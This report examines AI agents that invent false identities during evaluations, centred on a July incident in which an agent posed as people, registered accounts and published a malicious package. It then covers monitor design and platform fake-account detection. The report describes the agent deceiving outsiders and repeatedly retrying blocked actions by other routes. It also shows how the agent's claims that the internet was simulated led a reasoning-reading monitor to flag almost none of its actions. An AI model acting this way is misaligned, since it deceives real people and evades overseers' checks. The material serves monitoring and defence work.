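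Anthropic judged the July incident more harshly than its own four incidents. In September it wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in those four. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment.

### What to watch for during a run

Creating a false identity can take an agent a long time, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package between its 60th and 69th actions. It spent roughly actions 85 to 300 trying email providers, then looked for a phone number until about action 560. It published the package around action 1,400. A monitor that reacted to the first attempt to open an email account would have had about 1,300 actions to prevent publication.

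Few of those steps were harmful in themselves, and many legitimate tasks involve signing up for a service. The monitor therefore needs a list, written before the run, of the services the agent may join and the people it may contact. The table lists suggested conditions for raising an alert.

| Event | Alert when | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account registration | The agent starts signing up for an unlisted service | The task is to test a sign-up form |
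| Outgoing message | A post, email or file goes to an unlisted destination | The user asked for a bug report |
| Contact with outsiders | The agent collects someone's contact details, or a stranger replies | It needs to find out who maintains a program |
| Several identities | One run uses two or more names or email addresses | The task needs dummy users |
| Edits to past activity | The agent changes something an outsider has read or answered | It is correcting a typo |

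Two of these events together are much stronger evidence than either alone. A run that uses two names may be filling a test database, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for both names to then comment on the same stranger's page.

A monitor that reads only the agent's commands can miss the registration. The notes from the July run show that the agent posted to GitHub through scripts it had written and saved, so a later command might have shown only that a script was running. The evaluator should also keep a copy of every message that leaves the network. Those copies also make later edits easy to detect.

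The monitor should also compare runs. In July, agents in separate runs took over an account that another agent had created, so counting identities within each run would not have flagged the later runs. The agents' notes are a good place to search, because an agent has to write down a false name to keep using it after its history is condensed.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Developers often use a second model to read an agent's transcript, including its chain of thought, and flag misconduct. Anthropic tested one such monitor on the PyPI incident, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

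Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into a stranger's system. The same monitor would have flagged that run, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. It was hard to tell from the commands and results alone that the system belonged to an outsider.

It therefore makes sense to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate when either run raises an alert. This roughly doubles the cost and adds false alarms, but it would probably have caught both incidents.

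A monitor that searches the reasoning for thoughts about harm can also miss attacks because such thoughts are often absent. In the replays of the July run, models explicitly considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. Even for the model that did so most often, the search would have found nothing in more than 40% of attacks.

A monitor with the same abilities as the agent can notice what the agent overlooked, provided it is not given the agent's account of events. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the PyPI run, without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run.

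An evaluator could also pause the run and ask a copy of the agent whether its next step would affect anyone outside the exercise. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose its PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The first attempt to register an account is therefore a better time to ask than the last step before an attack. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read.

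Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos 5's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive because the translations can contain invented content, so such a signal is not yet a sound basis for an alert.

Refusals by the model that summarises an agent's reasoning might be another clue. One occurred during the July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues found them in 15% to 45% of their replays of an attack, depending on the model. Without a comparable figure for harmless hacking exercises, it is unclear how many false alarms this clue would produce.

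Blocking one action may not be enough. Anthropic tested the filter that Claude Code, its programming tool, uses to deny dangerous actions. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, but in replays the model often tried a similar action another way. An agent that registers a third account after GitHub has suspended it twice is doing the same thing. When an agent can reach real people, the evaluator should end the run.

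### Searching old transcripts

A monitor can also check runs that have already finished. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its incidents, but that search missed a set of runs with internet access. It found the fourth incident in those runs in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review more closely. The review found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious or worse.

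This is reassuring about attacks as serious as those four, but it is weaker evidence about fake identities, because an agent that registered one false account and then gave up might not have counted as severe. Finding four known incidents also gives little indication of how many unknown ones the search would miss. Anthropic could estimate that by planting a few hundred altered transcripts, some with only one false name, and counting how many the review found.

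A search of this kind comes too late for the people already deceived, but it can find accounts that are still active and identify training tasks that reward a model for inventing things. In some of Mythos 5's training tasks, for example, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model submitted made-up personal details because, it reasoned, the website was a mock-up. It was right about the website, but a model that learns this habit may do the same on a real registration page.

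### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs tasks and their environments. It completed the first phase with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most testing around the start of October. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

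These measures do not depend on the model's good behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An agent that cannot reach GitHub cannot register there, whatever it believes about the developers. Live monitoring covers tests that need some outside access and those where someone has misconfigured the network, as happened in Anthropic's four incidents.

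The July test revealed deception that earlier tests had not, partly because the agent was dealing with real websites. A sealed test is safer, but the model is more likely to notice that its surroundings are artificial. AISI tried to reduce this problem in its simulated scenarios by giving Opus 5 tools for details it tended to get wrong and letting it go back and correct its mistakes, but GPT-6 Astra still noticed that the scenarios were artificial.

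One compromise would be a private copy of a code-hosting site where real programmers who have agreed to take part act as maintainers. They would reply at human speed and make human mistakes, and no messages could reach anyone outside the test. It would be expensive, and the programmers would know to expect deception, so it would suit a few dozen runs better than 500.

Outside testing also depends on developers' cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release and paused some external cyber evaluations. The two organisations did share transcripts and findings about the July incident. AISI also included the model in its October study, but testing after release cannot prevent a model that invents people from reaching customers.

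### A test for the monitor

Evaluators publish how often models misbehave, but seldom how quickly their own monitors notice. Three numbers would make monitors comparable:

- the number of steps between the agent's first move towards a false identity and the first alert, counting each command or tool call as one step
- the number of people outside the task whom the agent reaches before the alert
- the number of false alarms per 1,000 harmless runs

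AISI already has about 300 complete attacks, because Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of its 500 runs. It could feed those transcripts to a monitor one step at a time and record when the monitor raises an alert, without running the agent again. Simulated maintainers would count as people, because outside a test the agent would have contacted real ones.

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the three numbers trade off.

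| Alert rule | Steps before the alert | People reached | False alarms per 1,000 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign-up for an unlisted service | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Any message to an unlisted person | 60 | 1 | 8 |
| Unusual network traffic | 900 | 3 | 1 |

In an evaluation of 122 runs, the size of AISI's in July, the strictest rule would produce about four false alarms. Staff could investigate them all in an afternoon, and no stranger would have received a message. At a company with a million agent runs, the same rule would produce 30,000 false alarms a day. The company might have software pause the flagged runs and ask the customer to confirm the sign-up, and reserve its investigators for agents that message strangers.

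The July incident is a baseline to improve on. AISI's alert came about three days after the first unsanctioned action, and one agent had contacted at least three people by the time staff ended the runs.

The harmless runs should include agents that test sign-up forms, report bugs and answer customers' emails. If none of the runs involves opening an account or writing to anyone, even a crude rule that flags all such actions will have no false alarms. There also have to be enough runs, because a monitor with no false alarms in 1,000 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about three per 1,000.

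Evaluators should report the median number of steps before an alert and the share of attacks that never set one off. If they averaged only the attacks that the monitor caught, a monitor that missed all the difficult ones could look fast. They should also publish results with and without the agent's reasoning, since Anthropic's monitor would have looked either nearly useless or fairly good on the same attack, depending on which result was reported. Some of the test attacks should come from models and scenarios that the monitor's designers have not seen. A rule based on the July transcript will catch Lena Brandt, but the next agent may invent a different kind of history and approach people on a different site.

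## Combining the signals, acting on them and testing the system

A platform or maintainer usually has only a few weak signals about a suspicious account, and must decide whether together they justify doing something.

### How weak signals add up

The likelihood ratio of a signal measures how much likelier it is to come from a deceptive agent than from an honest user:

likelihood ratio = share of deceptive agents that show the signal ÷ share of honest users who show it

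If a detector of AI-written text flags 50% of deceptive agents and 10% of honest users, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 5. A signal with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally common in both groups.

To combine signals, an analyst starts with the odds before seeing any of them and multiplies by each ratio:

final odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

In this example with invented numbers, one account in 1,000 is a deceptive agent, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A new account has the same browser fingerprint as one the platform just suspended (ratio 20), uses the same IP address (ratio 10) and writes posts that look AI-generated (ratio 5). The ratios multiply to 1,000, so the odds become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%. No single signal would have raised the probability above 2%.

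This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, but the first two aren't. A student who uses the same library computer as the suspended account's owner would match both the fingerprint and the address. The analyst should therefore calculate the address ratio only among accounts that match the fingerprint. If 90% of the deceptive accounts and 60% of the honest accounts in that group share the address, the ratio is 1.5 instead of 10.

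The language signal weakens as more honest people write with AI. If the detector starts flagging 45% of honest users, its ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability that the account is a deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals are independent | 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 | 50% |
| Fingerprint and address share a cause | 20 × 1.5 × 5 = 150 | 13% |
| Many honest users write with AI | 20 × 10 × 1.1 = 220 | 18% |
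| Both problems at once | 20 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 33 | 3% |

The absence of a signal is also evidence. With the original figures, the text detector misses 50% of deceptive agents and leaves 90% of honest users unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.56 and should cut the odds that an account is a deceptive agent almost in half. An analyst who counts only the incriminating signals will overestimate those odds.

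Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. Many donors never realised they had been cheated, so user reports were a poor guide. Meta now looks for a combination of donation appeals, links to outside payment services and signs of coordination. Real charities also ask for money and link to payment pages, so coordination is probably the strongest evidence of the three.

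Meta also removed about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It believes someone was letting them age for later use in scams. Dormant accounts give a detector little behaviour to analyse, but these had unusual registration data and Hindi names that no native speaker would choose, some of them unpronounceable. A language model could easily supply believable names, so odd names may not remain a useful signal.

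### How much evidence a response needs

A response makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to do to an honest user. If *p* is the probability that the account is deceptive, the platform should act when:

*p* > harm to an honest user ÷ (harm to an honest user + harm prevented)

Suppose a malicious software release would take up 1,000 hours of its users' time, and holding a proposed change for two days would take up two hours of an honest contributor's time. A hold is then worthwhile if *p* is above 2 ÷ 1,002, or 0.2%. Once the change is on hold, a ban prevents only whatever else the account might do. If preventing that would save 50 hours, and a wrongful ban would do an honest contributor harm equivalent to 450 hours in lost work and reputation, the project should ban the account only if *p* is above 90%.

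These figures are invented too, but they show why a hold needs much less evidence than a ban. In the three-signal example, a hold would be worthwhile even at 3%, while a ban would still be wrong at 50%. The threshold for a hold is so low that a project should delay nearly every stranger's change until someone has read it, as ordinary code review already does. A platform can't delay every message between strangers, so it has to save holds for actions that are hard to reverse.

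| Response | When it is useful | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Added friction, such as a daily limit on messages to strangers | The account is new and the evidence is thin | A slow start |
| Request for proof | The account has made a claim that it could support, such as who employs it | Loss of privacy; some people have no proof to give |
| Hold on the disputed action | The action is hard to undo, such as a payment or software release | Delay |
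| Warning to the person targeted | The platform knows something that she doesn't | An undeserved bad impression |
| Human review | The signals conflict, or the next step would be severe | A wait, and a stranger may read private messages |
| Removal | The evidence is strong and comes from independent signals | Loss of contacts, work and perhaps income |

A request for proof should address the specific doubt. A personhood credential, for example, does not show whether someone works for a particular bank.

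Warnings are useful against targeted deception because the recipient can check things that the platform can't. BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts* lists Facebook alerts about suspicious friend requests and WhatsApp warnings about linking a new device. A warning can simply state facts, for example that the account is two days old and has no friends in common with the recipient. People will probably stop reading warnings if too many appear on innocent requests.

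Meta has required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026). With starting odds of 1 to 999, reaching that level would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 19,000. That threshold is reasonable for a ban, but many probable fraudsters fall below it, and a platform needs another way to protect people from them. PPC Land also cites internal documents, reported by Reuters, showing that Meta charged suspected fraudsters higher advertising rates. Higher rates may discourage some of them but don't protect people who see the ads that still run.

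### Why removing one account may not be enough

Meta writes in its threat report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." The Russian influence campaign Doppelganger stopped suddenly on Meta's platforms in early 2026, then returned a month later with its old methods, while the people behind it also started several smaller campaigns. On a much smaller scale, the agent in the AISI incident registered again. A stock of aged accounts makes replacement even faster.

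Meta's *Security* page describes removing a whole network at once. The deception may continue while investigators look for the connected accounts, but they can limit the damage by first holding the risky action and warning the people targeted. They should also save the messages and registration records, which may help them recognise replacement accounts.

### Appeals

*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband through Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human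 review appeals.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had issued the bans reported in the press. The 13% figure is hard to judge without the number of mistakes, because it could mean 87 wrongful bans instead of 100, or 87,000 instead of 100,000.

A ban can hurt the victim of a false identity, as it did Athenia Rodney. Hackers seized the accounts she used to run a Juneteenth group, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and messaged Meta staff, but according to Constantin nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. When an established account suddenly changes its behaviour, a platform should consider locking it and contacting the owner before deleting it.

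The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* raises similar concerns. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that Meta was right to ban an Instagram user who threatened a journalist. But it criticised the lack of a step between accumulating strikes and a permanent ban for a serious violation, and suggested that a temporary suspension might sometimes be fairer. It also asked Meta to give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, allow written appeals and prioritise borderline cases for human review. Temporary suspension suits a suspected fabricated account when the evidence is uncertain, because it gives the owner time to respond.

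An agent can write a persuasive appeal, and a Mythos 5 agent has appealed a suspension while posing as a human. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence that existed before the dispute, such as a reply from an email address that has been on the account for years. Detailed reasons for a ban help deceptive operators learn what gave them away. A platform could tell the user which behaviour led to the ban, so that she can explain it, without publishing the exact threshold.

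### Testing with planted accounts

Real cases cannot show how many deceptive accounts a platform has missed. Schroeder and colleagues propose placing AI agents in synthetic networks that copy a platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, then using the results to adjust detectors. This is safe, but simulated users may respond differently from real people.

A platform could also test its live service with a red team, a group it authorises to attack its defences. The team would create, for example, 300 agent-run accounts with invented personas. These accounts would contact only volunteers who, unlike the users of r/changemyview, had agreed to receive deceptive messages at some point in the next few months. Neither the volunteers nor the platform's ordinary reviewers would know which messages were part of the test. A separate group would hold the list of planted accounts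 and shut down any that contacted someone who had not volunteered.

If the platform finds 225 of the 300 planted accounts, recall is 75%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Measuring recall for each language requires more accounts. Splitting the 300 among 15 languages leaves only 20 in each, and finding 15 of those 20 is compatible with a true recall of about 50% to 90%.

The test also needs honest accounts, including those of people who polish their posts with a chatbot, share a computer or navigate by keyboard. The false positive rate could be 0.5% overall but 5% among one-twentieth of users. Names are an obvious place to check for this, because a rule that catches implausible Hindi names might also catch real people whose names come from a smaller language or have unusual spellings.

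When testing on past cases, researchers should train the detector only on accounts from before a chosen date and test it on later ones. If they split the accounts at random, accounts from the same campaign may end up in both sets, and the detector can score well by recognising a campaign from its training data. If a campaign continues past the date, all its accounts should go in the same set.

A detector's speed matters as well as its recall. One that finds 90% of planted accounts after they have asked for money may protect fewer people than one that finds 60% before their first message. As in tests of monitors, the red team can record how long detection takes and how many people the accounts reach.

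The platform should repeat the test when new models come out, and rerun some of the old agents unchanged. If recall falls only for the new agents, they have become harder to detect. If it falls for both, the detector has probably developed a fault. The same volunteers could help test appeals by letting the platform suspend their accounts and measure how long honest people take to get them back.

### What Meta publishes about fake accounts

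Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter accounts before any user reported them.

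The 99.9% is the share of removed accounts that the platform found itself, which is different from recall. If a platform removes 1,000 fake accounts, 999 of which it found itself, and misses another 1,000, its proactive rate is 99.9% but its recall is 50%.

Meta's category also differs from fabricated accounts as defined here, because the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes personal profiles made for a business or a pet. The report excludes the millions of sign-up attempts that Meta blocks each day, so better blocking could reduce the number of removals. PPC Land notes that a high total can mean a larger problem, stricter enforcement or both.

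Influence operations make up a tiny share of totals this size. The six coordinated networks in Meta's report for the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them. The totals also do not separate accounts run by AI agents. Meta says in its August threat report that it has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale, but its count of fake accounts cannot confirm this because it excludes agents that Meta did not detect.

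Meta publishes some figures on mistaken enforcement, but they apparently cover content, not fake accounts. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because precision is measured only over enforcement actions, while the 0.1% is a share of all content, most of which stays up.

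Meta says in the same update that it will start using AI tools to help measure how common violating content is. If it did this for fake accounts too, the tools that estimate how many it missed might overlook the same personas as its detection tools. Planted accounts would provide an independent check.

PPC Land reports that Meta's American securities filings have not included numbers of false and duplicate accounts since 2023, which leaves investors with less information than they once had. VAB, a video advertising trade body, produced the analysis behind the report. It has a commercial interest in making Meta look risky to advertisers, but its totals for removed accounts come from Meta.

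### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which counts as a search engine, to the services covered by these rules. Smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

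The largest services must assess the systemic risks they create and take measures to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections and fundamental rights (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The companies publish their assessments each year along with outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found these documents long and often hard to understand. They built a searchable library of them.

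The Commission has begun to apply these duties to fake accounts. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of these ads, often automatically. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, making bulk reporting easier and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and can still respond before the Commission decides, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the final decision goes against Meta, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

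The Act also gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a platform directly for public data. For other data, a national regulator must first approve them and their project, which has been possible since 29 October 2025. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that this access covers only what is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks and the measures against them.

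Progress has been slow. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has also fined X for breaking the Act. In July it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

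Researchers could calculate how long fake accounts survive and how often appeals succeed without reading anyone's messages, if a platform gave them the dates on which a sample of accounts were created, flagged, removed and restored. They would still need planted accounts to estimate how many fake accounts the platform never finds.
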